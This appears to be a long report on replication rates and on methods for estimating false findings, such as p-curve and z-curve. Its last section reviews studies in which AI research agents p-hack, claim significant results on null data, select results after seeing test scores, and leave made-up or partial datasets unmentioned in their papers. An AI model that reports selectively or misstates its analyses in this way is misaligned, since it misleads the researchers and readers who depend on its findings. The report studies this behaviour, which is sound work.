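SCORE covered more fields than any of these projects. Its teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 journals of business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. They found a statistically significant effect that matched the original pattern for 151 claims (55.1%). Some papers contributed more claims than others, and when Tyner and colleagues weighted every paper equally, the rate was 49.3%.

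If the published effects were accurate, small replication samples can't explain the failures to replicate. The median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect. Some had less power, but on that assumption about 93% of the papers would still have been expected to replicate.

Where both results could be expressed as r, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In a comparison of two equal groups, that is roughly a fall from d = 0.5 to d = 0.2. Measured by r², the share of variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, the typical effect shrank by 82%. Four papers in five had a smaller effect in the replication.

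Success rates differed less between fields than the fields' reputations might suggest. Counted by paper, they ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, with psychology at 49%, but only 13 education papers were tested, and chance could easily produce differences of this size. Replications of about 40% of the papers used existing data, such as another survey, instead of a new experiment, and they succeeded about as often as the rest.

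For 24 claims (8.8%), the replication found a significant effect with the opposite pattern. If none of the 274 effects existed, we would expect about seven such results by chance. This comparison is rough because claims from the same paper are not independent, but some of the reversals probably reflect real differences in people, periods or procedures. That makes it harder to treat every failed replication as evidence that the original effect never existed.

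### Checking the original numbers

Checking whether the published numbers follow from the original data takes a reproduction, not a replication. The projects' names have blurred this distinction. The 2015 replications were published as the "Reproducibility Project: Psychology", a name for which Lakens apologises on behalf of the group in *Replication Studies*.

SCORE ran a study of reproduction separate from its robustness study, in which several researchers reanalysed each data set. For *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and emailed the authors when they could not find it. They obtained the authors' data for 146 papers (24.3%) and rebuilt the data set from its original sources for some of the others. They counted a result as approximately reproduced if every number came within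 15% of the published one and p-values differed by no more than .05.

| What the analysts had | Papers | Reproduced exactly | Reproduced at least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83 | 75% | 88% |
| The authors' data only | 22 | 43% | 73% |
| A data set rebuilt from its sources | 40 | 11% | 38% |
| All papers tested | 145 | 53% | 72% |

A failure in the last group may be the analyst's fault, since papers seldom describe every step between the raw data and the final table. A larger problem is that readers could not check most papers because the data were unavailable. If those papers count as failures, the share reproduced at least approximately falls from 72% to 17.5%.

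Data was available for 16% of papers in journals with no rules on sharing, and for 66% to 100% of papers in journals that required it. Journals that require sharing may also attract more careful authors, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Brodeur et al. (2026) examined 110 newer papers in economics and political science, all from journals that require authors to share data and code. According to Saunders in *Half the Building Is Still Standing*, about 85% could be reproduced.

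Recent psychology did worse in a project by the Institute for Replication, which organises independent checks of published papers. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, September 2026) summarised 67 reports on 64 articles that *Psychological Science* had published in 2024 and 2025. The teams fully reproduced the results in 39 reports (58.2%) when they started from the authors' final data set, but in only 19 (28.4%) when they started from the raw data. Authors had often shared the last steps of the analysis but not the earlier steps of excluding participants and constructing variables, where analytic flexibility can enter.

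The teams found a coding or reporting problem in about 63% of cases. Most of the problems were minor, but about a quarter of all articles had one that could affect the estimates or their interpretation. In 42 of the 50 reports on preregistered work, the teams found that the authors had departed from their plan, and in 17 of those 42 the authors had disclosed none of the changes.

### Thirteen ways to judge a replication

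SCORE's 49.3% success rate depends on the usual significance test. Tyner and colleagues applied 12 other measures, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The table shows how a made-up pair of studies with SCORE's median values would do on seven of the measures. The original finds r = 0.25 with 206 people, and the replication finds r = 0.10 with 545.

| What counts as success | SCORE papers that passed | The made-up pair |
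|---|---|---|
| The two studies combined are significant | 75% | Passes |
| The replication does not rule out effects the original had at least a one in three chance of detecting | 69% | Passes |
| The replication's estimate is within the range predicted from the original, allowing for chance in both | 51% | Barely passes |
| The replication is significant, with the original pattern | 49% | Passes |
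| The replication's estimate is inside the original's 95% confidence interval | 39% | Fails |
| The replication's data are at least ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none | 35% | Fails |
| The original's estimate is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% | Fails |

The measures give different results because they test different things. Together, an original study and its replication can be fairly good evidence for some effect and equally good evidence that the original exaggerated it. Combining the two studies is the most generous test because it includes the original result, which was always positive. The confidence-interval tests are harsh. Even two unbiased studies of equal size would fail one of these tests about 17% of the time, and a replication can fail by finding a larger effect than the original did.

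Lakens (2026) objects to giving the 13 measures equal weight. In his view, a replication tests whether researchers can make the same basic statement again after collecting new data. SCORE's teams had registered their plans, chosen large samples and fixed a significance threshold, so their studies were designed for the significance test. I find this persuasive when the original claim was only that an effect exists. But a doctor or a government deciding whether to act on a finding usually needs to know the size of the effect, and an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter.

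The choice of measure also lets replicators report selectively. In *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, Villaseñor Agúndez and Nax (2026) compared 31 replication projects and found signs that projects reporting the confidence-interval measure tended towards extreme results. They found no overall improvement in replication rates over time.

*Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, September 2026) tested the measures of replication success, using calculations based on the characteristics of SCORE's data. At typical sample sizes, none of the measures could reliably show whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information.

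They then estimated the effect behind each pair of original and replication studies, using methods that correct for bias in the original. The combined estimates were much closer to the replication's result than to the original's. Depending on the method, they could reject the hypothesis of no effect for 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs. So many of the claimed effects probably exist but are much smaller than the original papers reported. These figures depend on how well the methods correct for the original's bias, which nobody can observe directly.

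### How low is a 50% success rate?

Effect sizes are bound to shrink somewhat when replicators choose only positive results, because significant estimates tend to be too high, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In a set of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues found that about 90% of claims were significant, so they removed few results by choosing only positive ones. Most of the filtering must have happened before or during publication, which weakens regression to the mean as the innocent explanation it is sometimes said to be for failed replications.

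Selection for significance may not explain the whole decline. If the true r is 0.10, about 30% of studies with 206 people will produce a significant result, and those significant estimates will average about 0.18, below the published median of 0.25. The comparison is crude because studies vary widely in size and effect, but flexible analysis may have added some of the remaining inflation.

Rubin, in *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, argues that nobody can call the rate low without saying what it should be. Researchers could get close to 100% by testing only what they already know. Exploratory work should fail more often than work that will guide policy, and there is no agreed target for either. Rubin therefore compares the results with what people expected, which across six forecasting studies was that about 63% of findings would replicate. About 50% did. He doubts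 that a gap of 13 percentage points amounts to a crisis, and suggests teaching people to expect fewer findings to replicate. Hochstrasser (2026), in *Reproducibility isn’t everything*, reports that Ilka Gleibs, who worked on SCORE's replications, also takes an optimistic view.

Rubin is right that there is no correct rate for science as a whole. But most forecasters already knew about the controversy, so they probably expected less than the papers' first readers did. The published effects also provide a benchmark, because SCORE's teams should have had a 93% success rate if those effects had been accurate. A field that pursues unlikely ideas can still report effect sizes accurately, although selecting results for statistical significance would keep its success rate somewhat below that benchmark.

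### Why a replication rate is not a false-discovery rate

It is tempting to conclude from SCORE that 45% of the claims were false positives. But a replication can miss a real effect, and occasionally it finds one that does not exist. If F is the false-discovery rate among the claims tested, and P is the replications' average power to detect the effects that are real, then

replication rate = (1 − F) × P + F × 0.025

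The last term accounts for the 2.5% chance that a nonexistent effect produces a significant result in the original direction. Researchers know the replication rate but not P, which depends on the true size of the real effects. For a replication with 99.6% power to detect the original effect, the same 55.1% success rate could mean any of the following.

| True size of the real effects, relative to the original estimates | Power (P) | False-discovery rate (F) |
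|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6% | 46% |
| 75% | 93% | 42% |
| 50% | 64% | 14% |

If the real effects were a little under half their published size, F would be zero. These figures show only how widely the false-discovery rate can vary when the replication rate stays the same. They are not estimates for SCORE, because the calculation uses the same power for every replication.

The replication rate also hardly depends on whether an effect is zero or tiny. With 545 people, an effect of exactly zero has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant result in the original direction, and a true r of 0.01 has about a 4% chance. Only the first counts towards the false-discovery rate, though for practical purposes both original findings were wrong. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* prefers measures such as the probability of replication because they don't require anyone to decide which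 effects are exactly zero.

In 2018, Wilson and Wixted tried to estimate how many original findings were false positives by counting the replications that came out in the opposite direction. When there is no effect, about half should do so. *Wilson and Wixted's False False-Positive Rates* argues that their method depends on a false assumption. SCORE's 24 significant reversals are another reason for caution, because chance would produce fewer even if all 274 effects were zero.

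## Estimating the share of false findings from published statistics

A large replication project takes years, and its success rate still leaves the false-discovery rate uncertain. Several researchers have instead tried to estimate the false-discovery rate from published p-values. This might work because the p-values of false positives and true positives are distributed differently.

When there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Of the significant ones, a fifth should be below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. Real effects produce more low p-values, and the more power a study has, the closer to zero its p-value tends to be. These are the expected shares for an ordinary two-sided test:

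| Where the significant results come from | p below 0.01 | p between 0.04 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 20% | 20% |
| Real effects, 10% power | 28% | 16% |
| Real effects, 35% power | 45% | 10% |
| Real effects, 80% power | 74% | 3% |
| Half from no effect, half from real effects at 80% power | 47% | 12% |

A literature of real effects studied at 35% power has almost the same p-values as one in which half the significant results are false positives and the rest come from high-powered studies. To estimate the share of false positives, a statistician therefore has to assume something about the p-values that real effects produce.

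### Jager and Leek's estimate of 14%

Jager and Leek (2013), in *Empirical estimates suggest most published medical research is true*, searched the abstracts of 77,430 papers that five leading medical journals had published from 2000 to 2010, and collected 5,322 p-values. They kept those below 0.05 and treated them as a mixture of two groups. False positives should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. For true positives they used a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that can pile up near zero, and cut it off at 0.05. If π₀ is the share of false positives, then

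density of p = π₀ × (even distribution) + (1 − π₀) × (cut-off beta distribution)

A program found the π₀ and the beta curve that made the collected p-values most likely. It allowed for authors who round a p-value to 0.01 or report only that it is below 0.01.

The p-values just under 0.05 are especially informative because few true positives fall there. A fifth of false positives should have p-values between 0.04 and 0.05, so if only 4% of all significant p-values lie in that range, false positives can make up at most about 20% of the total.

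Jager and Leek estimated π₀ at 14%, give or take one percentage point. Estimates for individual journals ranged from 11% for the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *American Journal of Epidemiology* to 19% for *The Lancet*, and they did not rise significantly over the decade. Jager and Leek concluded that the medical literature was a reliable record of scientific progress.

The journal *Biostatistics* published the work in 2014 with six commentaries. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) summarises their main objections. Ioannidis and Steven Goodman pointed out that abstracts are a poor sample of what researchers find. Many studies report only confidence intervals in their abstracts, and the p-values that do appear tend to be low. Goodman added that p-values from the same abstract can be highly correlated. Ten p-values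 from one group of patients carry less information than ten from separate studies, so the margin of one percentage point was too narrow.

Another commentary, by Martijn Schuemie and his co-authors, raised the problem of confounding. Coffee drinkers may get more lung cancer because more of them smoke. In a large enough study, that association will have a p-value near zero, and Jager and Leek's method will count it as a true positive even if the researchers conclude that coffee causes lung cancer. The method can only detect errors due to chance, yet Jager and Leek had taken the low estimate for the epidemiology journal, which publishes many observational studies, as a sign that error rates are similar across types of research.

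Andrew Gelman and Keith O'Rourke objected to counting only effects of exactly zero as false. They thought it more useful to ask how often a published effect has the wrong direction or is badly exaggerated. Leek had already answered a similar criticism in *Why I disagree with Andrew Gelman's critique of my paper* (2013), calling it mainly semantic. He argued that if no effect is ever exactly zero, all published research is true by Ioannidis's original standard. This is a fair reply to Ioannidis's model, but it does not help a doctor who needs to know whether a reported benefit is roughly the right size.

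### What p-curve can and cannot tell

Simonsohn, Nelson and Simmons introduced p-curve in 2014 for a narrower purpose than estimating the share of false findings. Simonsohn (2025) describes that purpose in *P-curve works in practice* as helping to rule out selective reporting as the only explanation for a set of significant results.

The analyst takes the p-value of the main result from each study, discards any above 0.05 and plots the distribution of the rest. The plot would be flat if none of the effects existed and researchers published only the results that reached significance by chance. If low p-values are the most common, at least some of the effects are probably real. A cluster just under 0.05 suggests that researchers kept adjusting their analyses until they reached significance. A formal test then checks whether the p-values are lower than a flat distribution would give.

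Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index, tried the method on 119 studies by Leif Nelson, one of its inventors. Of the significant p-values, 57% were below 0.01 and only 6% were between 0.04 and 0.05. The test firmly rejected the hypothesis that all the results were false positives, but it did not show how many were. By the rough calculation above, up to about 30% still could be. A few strong effects can also hide manipulation in other studies in the set. *Star Wars at Central Banks* (2021), a study of economic research from the Reserve Bank of Australia, warns that p-curve misses many cases of bias.

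P-curve can also estimate the average power of the studies, but it overestimates it when they differ widely in power. It fits a single level of power to all of them, and the tiny p-values from a few high-powered studies pull that level up. According to *Is Z-Curve Just Another P-Curve* (2026), also from Schimmack's blog, p-curve predicted that 91% of the replications in the 2015 psychology project would succeed, but 36% did. Schimmack promotes a rival method, but *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* also reports that p-curve overestimates effect sizes when the true effects vary.

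In *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure*, Morey and Davis-Stober (2025) recommended that researchers stop using the p-curve tests. They showed that the tests are inadmissible, meaning another test would do at least as well in every situation and better in some. The tests can also violate monotonicity, so stronger evidence in one study can make the evidence from the whole set look weaker.

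P-curve's tests are also extremely sensitive to p-values close to 0.05. The 2015 version divides each p-value by 0.05, converts the result to a z-score and adds up the scores. A p-value of 0.049 contributes 2.05 to the total and one of 0.04999 contributes 3.54, although the two studies provide practically the same evidence. Simonsohn accepts that p-curve can have the properties its critics describe but thinks they matter little in practice. He may be right about large sets of p-values with a clear pattern, but in a small set, one p-value just below 0.05 could change the result.

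### Sorić's upper bound

*Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (Schimmack, Bartoš and Bobrovitz, 2023) estimates only the largest share of false positives that fits the data, because tiny effects are hard to tell from absent ones. It uses a formula that Branko Sorić published in 1989. The formula requires the discovery rate, D, which is the share of all tests that come out significant.

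Suppose researchers run 1,000 tests and 300 are significant, so D is 30%. The share of false positives is highest if the researchers detected every real effect, because then all 700 non-significant results came from tests of effects that do not exist. Those 700 are 95% of such tests, so there were about 737 in total, and 37 of them gave false positives. That is 12% of the 300 significant results. In general,

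maximum false-discovery rate = (1/D − 1) × α/(1 − α)

where α is the significance threshold, here 0.05. If only 10% of tests are significant, the maximum is 47%.

The formula requires the discovery rate before researchers and journals filtered the results, and nobody can observe that rate. The published discovery rate can't be substituted for it. In SCORE's set of 200 papers, the published rate was 89.6%, which gives a maximum false discovery rate of 0.6% and would mean that almost none of the findings were false positives.

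### How z-curve estimates the missing results

Schimmack developed z-curve with Jerry Brunner and later František Bartoš to estimate the discovery rate before selection. It works in five steps:

1. Convert each p-value to a z-score, the estimate divided by its standard error. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.96, and one of 0.001 becomes 3.29.
2. Keep only the significant results, those above 1.96.
3. Treat them as a mixture of seven groups of studies, whose z-scores scatter around 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 6. These groups have 5%, 17%, 52%, 85% and then almost 100% power. Find the mixture that best fits the significant results.
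4. Divide the number of significant results in each group by the group's power, to estimate how many studies researchers ran.
5. Divide all the significant results by all the estimated studies. This gives the expected discovery rate, which goes into Sorić's formula.

Schimmack and colleagues applied z-curve to clinical trials published since 2000 in *PLoS Medicine* and four of Jager and Leek's five journals. They also fixed several faults that the commentaries had identified. They included confidence intervals when an abstract gave no p-value, and used only one result from each of 6,056 abstracts. Of these results, 69.7% were significant, but the z-curve estimate of the discovery rate before selection was 30% (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%). By Sorić's formula, at most 13% of the significant results were false positives.

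The results for individual journals were much less stable. *The Lancet* had the highest estimate in Jager and Leek's study but the lowest in this one, at 7%. *JAMA*'s estimate was 29%, with an interval from 15% to 55%.

Chen and colleagues analysed a much larger set of 326,060 results from medical abstracts in the MEDLINE database. Assuming that small effects are more common than large ones, they estimated that a significant result was 11 to 21 times as likely to appear in an abstract as a non-significant one. Under that assumption, their figures imply a discovery rate of 26% to 33%, close to the z-curve estimate for trials.

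Bartoš and Schimmack's software includes the original results from the 2015 psychology replication project as an example. Z-curve estimates the discovery rate for these results before selection at 39%, with an interval of 7% to 70%. Sorić's maximum false discovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 70%. The table compares the estimates, with 95% intervals where available.

| Literature | Method | False positives among significant results |
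|---|---|---|
| Five medical journals, 2000–2010 | Jager and Leek | 14% |
| Clinical trials in five medical journals since 2000 | Jager and Leek's method | 19% (17% to 20%) |
| The same trials | z-curve | At most 13% (8% to 21%) |
| MEDLINE abstracts, 2000–2018 | Sorić's formula with Chen and colleagues' figures | At most 11% to 15% |
| Original studies in the 2015 psychology project | z-curve | At most 8% (2% to 70%) |
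| Product changes meant to reduce excessive gambling | z-curve | At most 12% (2% to 94%) |

The central estimates are fairly similar, but for psychology and gambling research the intervals are so wide that the data hardly constrain the answer.

### Why z-curve needs many studies

The fourth step can magnify a small mistake. Suppose z-curve sorts 100 significant results into 40 from studies with 85% power, 50 from studies with 52% power and ten from studies with 17% power. Producing these results would take about 200 studies, so the discovery rate is about 50% and Sorić's maximum is 5%. If the ten results from the weakest studies were really false positives, each would imply 20 studies instead of six. The total would be about 340 studies, the discovery rate would fall to 29%, and the maximum would rise to 13%. Yet the ten p-values would look much the same in both cases, with about three below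 0.01 in the first and about two in the second.

The statistician Erik van Zwet, a co-author of Chen's paper, demonstrated the problem by simulation. In *Concerns about the z-curve method* (2026), he drew samples of 100 studies from a simulated population in which 25% of studies had no effect and 75% had very high power. In 40 of 100 samples, z-curve entirely missed the studies with no effect. Its 95% intervals contained the true discovery rate only 65% of the time.

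Schimmack objected that real literatures do not look like this. Van Zwet then tried a more realistic mixture in *Once more about the z-curve method* (2026), with about 25 significant results per sample. The actual discovery rate was 25%, but the average estimate was 35%. Using that estimate instead of the actual rate would lower Sorić's maximum from 16% to 10%.

Bartoš accepted that this scenario was realistic and added a warning to the software for sets of fewer than 300 significant results. Schimmack thought the warning unnecessary and suggested a limit of about 50, citing simulations in which the intervals worked well. He also pointed out in *Concerns About Z-Curve* (2026) that the criticism did not affect z-curve's other estimate, the average power of the significant studies. This is true, but Sorić's formula needs the discovery rate. Chen and colleagues also found in simulations that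 z-curve's intervals were often too narrow, particularly for quantities that depend on the missing results.

### Predicted and actual replication rates

Z-curve's estimate of average power is also the expected success rate if researchers repeated every significant study exactly, with the original sample sizes. For the 2015 psychology project the estimate is 62%, which is much better than p-curve's 91% but still far above the 36% of replications that succeeded. The comparison is rough because the replicators chose new sample sizes.

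Schimmack and colleagues recognise that this prediction tends to be too high. They suggest treating the expected discovery rate as a worst case, because replications always differ somewhat from the originals. For clinical trials they therefore predict a replication rate between 30% and 65%, a range wide enough to be hard to prove wrong. In the psychology project, the expected discovery rate was 39%, and the actual replication rate was slightly below this worst case.

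### How flexible analysis misleads these methods

All three methods assume that a significant result's chance of publication does not depend on how far its p-value falls below the threshold. Researchers break this assumption if they run several analyses and report the one with the smallest p-value. If they choose from 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, 28% of the significant results they report will have p-values below 0.01, the same share as in studies of real effects with 10% power.

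The simulations in which Simmons and colleagues combined four kinds of flexibility imply an even more misleading pattern. If researchers always reported their smallest p-value, about 35% of their significant p-values would be below 0.01 even with no real effect. A statistician who saw only the significant p-values could easily conclude that many of the effects were real.

Flexible analysis can also do the opposite and make real effects look like false positives. This can happen when researchers stop as soon as they reach significance, because their p-values then pile up just under 0.05. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this distortion by using only z-scores above 2.1, which leaves out results that barely reached significance. The cutoff does not help when researchers publish the largest of several effects. *A Response to Pek et al.'s Commentary on Z-Curve* defends the method but concedes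 that z-curve can overestimate power in that case.

Flexible analysis also invalidates Sorić's upper bound, because the formula assumes that tests of absent effects come out significant only 5% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses tested at 35% power, 56% of the significant results were false without bias, and Sorić's formula gives a maximum of 61%, which is above the true share. With Ioannidis's bias term set at 0.2, the false share was 82%, but the formula gives a maximum of only 15%. The bound would be just as wrong if an auditor could see all 1,000 results and didn't have to estimate any.

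The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices. Most papers report many tests, and the main result is not always obvious. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, the source of the gambling estimate above, repeated its z-curve analysis with different choices. Its estimates of the maximum false-discovery rate ranged from 4% to 46%, and the highest came from using the largest p-value in each study.

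### Why estimates of 14% and over 50% can coexist

Some of the disagreement with Ioannidis comes from comparing different kinds of research. Schimmack and colleagues note that their figure for trials is close to his 15% for good randomised trials. His estimates above 50% were for weaker kinds of study. None of the medical estimates in the table comes from a sample of these weaker studies, and most come from leading journals. Leek concluded in *Is most science false* (2013) that most published research is probably not false, but acknowledged that this depends on the definitions.

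Part of the disagreement is about bias, and p-values cannot resolve that part. Ioannidis's model allows for bias, but Jager and Leek's method and z-curve mostly take published p-values as given, so they count a confounded or fabricated result with a very small p-value as a true positive. For example, including the fabricated insurance study of honesty pledges would have lowered their estimates of the share of false findings in psychology.

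Estimates of the share of false findings differ partly because people mean different things by "false". Chen and colleagues describe a trial in which treatment to clear patients of MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, reduced the risk of infection by 30%, with a p-value of 0.03. Based on the other MEDLINE results, they estimate a probability of at least 91% that the treatment's effect is in the reported direction. But an identical trial would have only about a one in three chance of reaching significance again, and the best estimate of the effect is about a third smaller than the published one.

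The exaggeration is much worse in weaker studies. At 10% power, the average significant result overstates the true effect almost fourfold. If every study in a field tested a real effect with that little power, the field's false-discovery rate would be zero, but most of its published effects would be far too large. They would therefore count as false findings under this report's definition.

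## Search and selective reporting by AI research agents

Estimates based on published p-values go wrong when researchers try several analyses and report the best one, and research agents can do this much faster than people. The chance of at least one false positive is 64% in 20 independent tests and over 99% in 100. A person who writes and runs every analysis herself will usually stop long before 100, but an agent can run that many in one session.

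In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes giving Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, data on the behaviour of 100 people and asking whether there were any interesting patterns. A few minutes later the agent reported that it had run all the pairwise correlations and group comparisons, and that the strongest result linked higher education to fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). If nothing in the data were related, 36 independent tests would have an even chance of producing at least one p-value that low, and nine variables make 36 pairs. The agent disclosed its search, but a researcher who copied only the result into a paper would hide the search from readers.

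*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents.

### What agents report when there is nothing to find

Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the agent, they reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported any significant result would need about 15 tests to reach 54%, 41 to reach 88% and 76 to reach 98%. The researchers encouraged this by asking for a finding rather than asking whether there was one.

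Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, used a more neutral prompt. Each agent received a sample of 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. It built a forecasting model and judged whether the model would beat the historical average on later data. The instructions allowed it to conclude that no model would. In 110 of the samples, nothing predicted returns, so any claim of success was a false positive. In another 80, one predictor had a weak real effect.

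Liu compared the agents with a standard regression test, corrected to require stronger evidence as more predictors are tried. In a second experiment, he told three of the agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of "no predictability" at the 5% level after accounting for every model they had tried.

| | False positives, neutral prompt | False positives, 5% rule | Real effects detected, neutral prompt | Real effects detected, 5% rule |
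|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 0% | 57% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 1% | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | Not tested | 44% | Not tested |
| Corrected test | 8% | – | 56% | – |

The agents were somewhat skeptical. In 51% of the 80 null samples that Liu examined most closely, at least one predictor looked significant before correction, but the agents claimed success in only 16% to 42% of them. These samples happened to contain more misleading predictors than usual, which may have raised the agents' rates somewhat. Even so, every agent claimed success more often than the corrected test gave a significant result on the same data.

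Opus and Terra detected more real effects than the test, but only because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu loosened the test to produce as many false positives as each agent, none of the three commercial agents clearly outperformed it, and Qwen did worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, an agent with Opus's rates under the neutral prompt would report about 377 successes, 80% of them false. With the 5% rule, the false share would fall to about 35%, but the agent would miss more than half of the real effects. Sol found almost nothing under the rule.

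### Selection built into the system

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two AI research agents that take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that it could not have appeared in the underlying models' training data. The agents had to develop a method for classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles".

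The experiments looked for four faults:

- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** The systems had to pick four of 20 data sets for their evaluation, and could see the best previous score on each. They tended to pick those with high previous scores, which were the easier ones, or simply the first few on the list. They did not favour data sets on which their own methods did well.
- **Data leakage**, meaning that information from the test data gets into training. Neither system looked at the test data during training. But both sometimes made up their own data sets, or used only part of the data provided, and did not mention it in the paper.
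- **Misusing metrics.** Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked whichever measure of performance flattered them. The choice could depend on the order in which the instructions listed the measures, though, and sometimes a system replaced the one the user had asked for.
- **Selecting results afterwards.** Both systems have an internal scoring step that decides which experiments to report. This step could see the test results, and it systematically favoured experiments with high test scores, even when their training or validation results were weak.

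The last fault, picking the best result after seeing the scores, is the clearest case of selective reporting. Suppose a system tests 20 methods on 1,000 items each, and every method has a true accuracy of 70%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 2.7 percentage points too high on average. A paper reporting only that score would present the excess as an improvement, although it came entirely from picking the luckiest of 20 equally accurate methods.

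A reader can seldom see this in the finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model check for such faults, it classified 51% of cases correctly from the paper alone, about the rate expected by chance. With the system's logs and code as well, it got 74% right. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. For the others, outsiders have no more access to the discarded experiments than they have to a psychologist's unpublished studies.

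### When the user wants a particular answer

Asher and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents, both unprompted and under pressure, would "p-hack", meaning adjust an analysis until its result is significant. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) cites that study and Luo's for the claim that AI scientist systems p-hack frequently and without human direction. Luo's results support only part of this. The two systems' scoring step selected favourable results without any instruction to do so, but the same experiments found no peeking at test data and no deliberate misuse of metrics.

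In some experiments, even direct pressure hardly changed the agents' estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using survey data that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed. Those teams' estimates had ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code (with the model Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts.

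The first prompt was neutral, and the second told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate barely changed, going from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. The human teams' estimates varied with their views, averaging −0.013 among researchers opposed to immigration and −0.001 among neutral ones. That difference is small, and a belief stated in a prompt may not have the same effect as one a person holds.

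The third prompt told the agent to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, and Codex's rose from 23% to 25%. Chance could explain both changes. But Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with two under the neutral prompt. For Codex, the number rose only from three to five.

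Much weaker hints can also change an agent's conclusion. Liu added one sentence to the forecasting task, saying either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work. On identical data, Opus claimed success in 61% of samples after the optimistic sentence and 32% after the sceptical one, while Terra did so in 87% and 34%. The optimistic sentence could be useful if true, but it also raised the number of success claims in samples that contained no signal.

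In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) call this kind of stability "integrity". A model has integrity if its conclusion does not change when someone adds an irrelevant hint about the desired answer. They distinguish this from intelligence, the ability to reach the right conclusion, and suggest that more capable models may have less integrity. If so, more capable models will not automatically fix the problem.

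### Why the written conclusion may be the weak point

Claude Code could reach a different conclusion without changing its estimates. Under the neutral prompt, it produced about 53 estimates per run, compared with 16 for a typical human team. Roughly ten of the 53 were significantly negative, so it always had some results to cite in favour of the hypothesis.

A decision rule written in advance makes this harder. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained such a rule. One, for example, counted the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six outcomes were significantly negative. Under the third prompt, eight plans contained a rule, and the number of conclusions that quoted one fell from ten to two. At least ten of the 12 runs without a rule concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. In another run, the agent adopted a rule after seeing the results, and counted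 the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 estimates pointed in the right direction.

Another analyst can rerun an agent's code and check every number, but deciding which results count as support for a hypothesis takes judgment. Human researchers have the same freedom in describing their results. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in what the 73 teams concluded. Drug companies' articles on antidepressants presented failed trials as successes, largely by emphasizing a different outcome. In an automated pipeline, the person or agent writing the overall safety assessment will probably read the conclusions of most studies but few of their regressions.

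The stable estimates cover everything the agents ran, not what they chose to present, so they do not show whether the agents reported selectively. Gunsilius and colleagues measured that choice by rerunning agents on random parts of a data set, which is possible because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the data. They compared how often an agent chose an analysis when its result looked favourable with how often it chose that analysis overall. If the first rate is twice the second, the reported p-value is half what it should be, so a reported 0.03 should be 0.06.

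On well-known data about minimum wages and employment, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna tried to limit its own search, but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of analyses, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which analyses to count after looking at the data.

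### What replaces career rewards

Agents have no careers and do not lose jobs over null results, but the people who use, build and train them can still create similar pressures.

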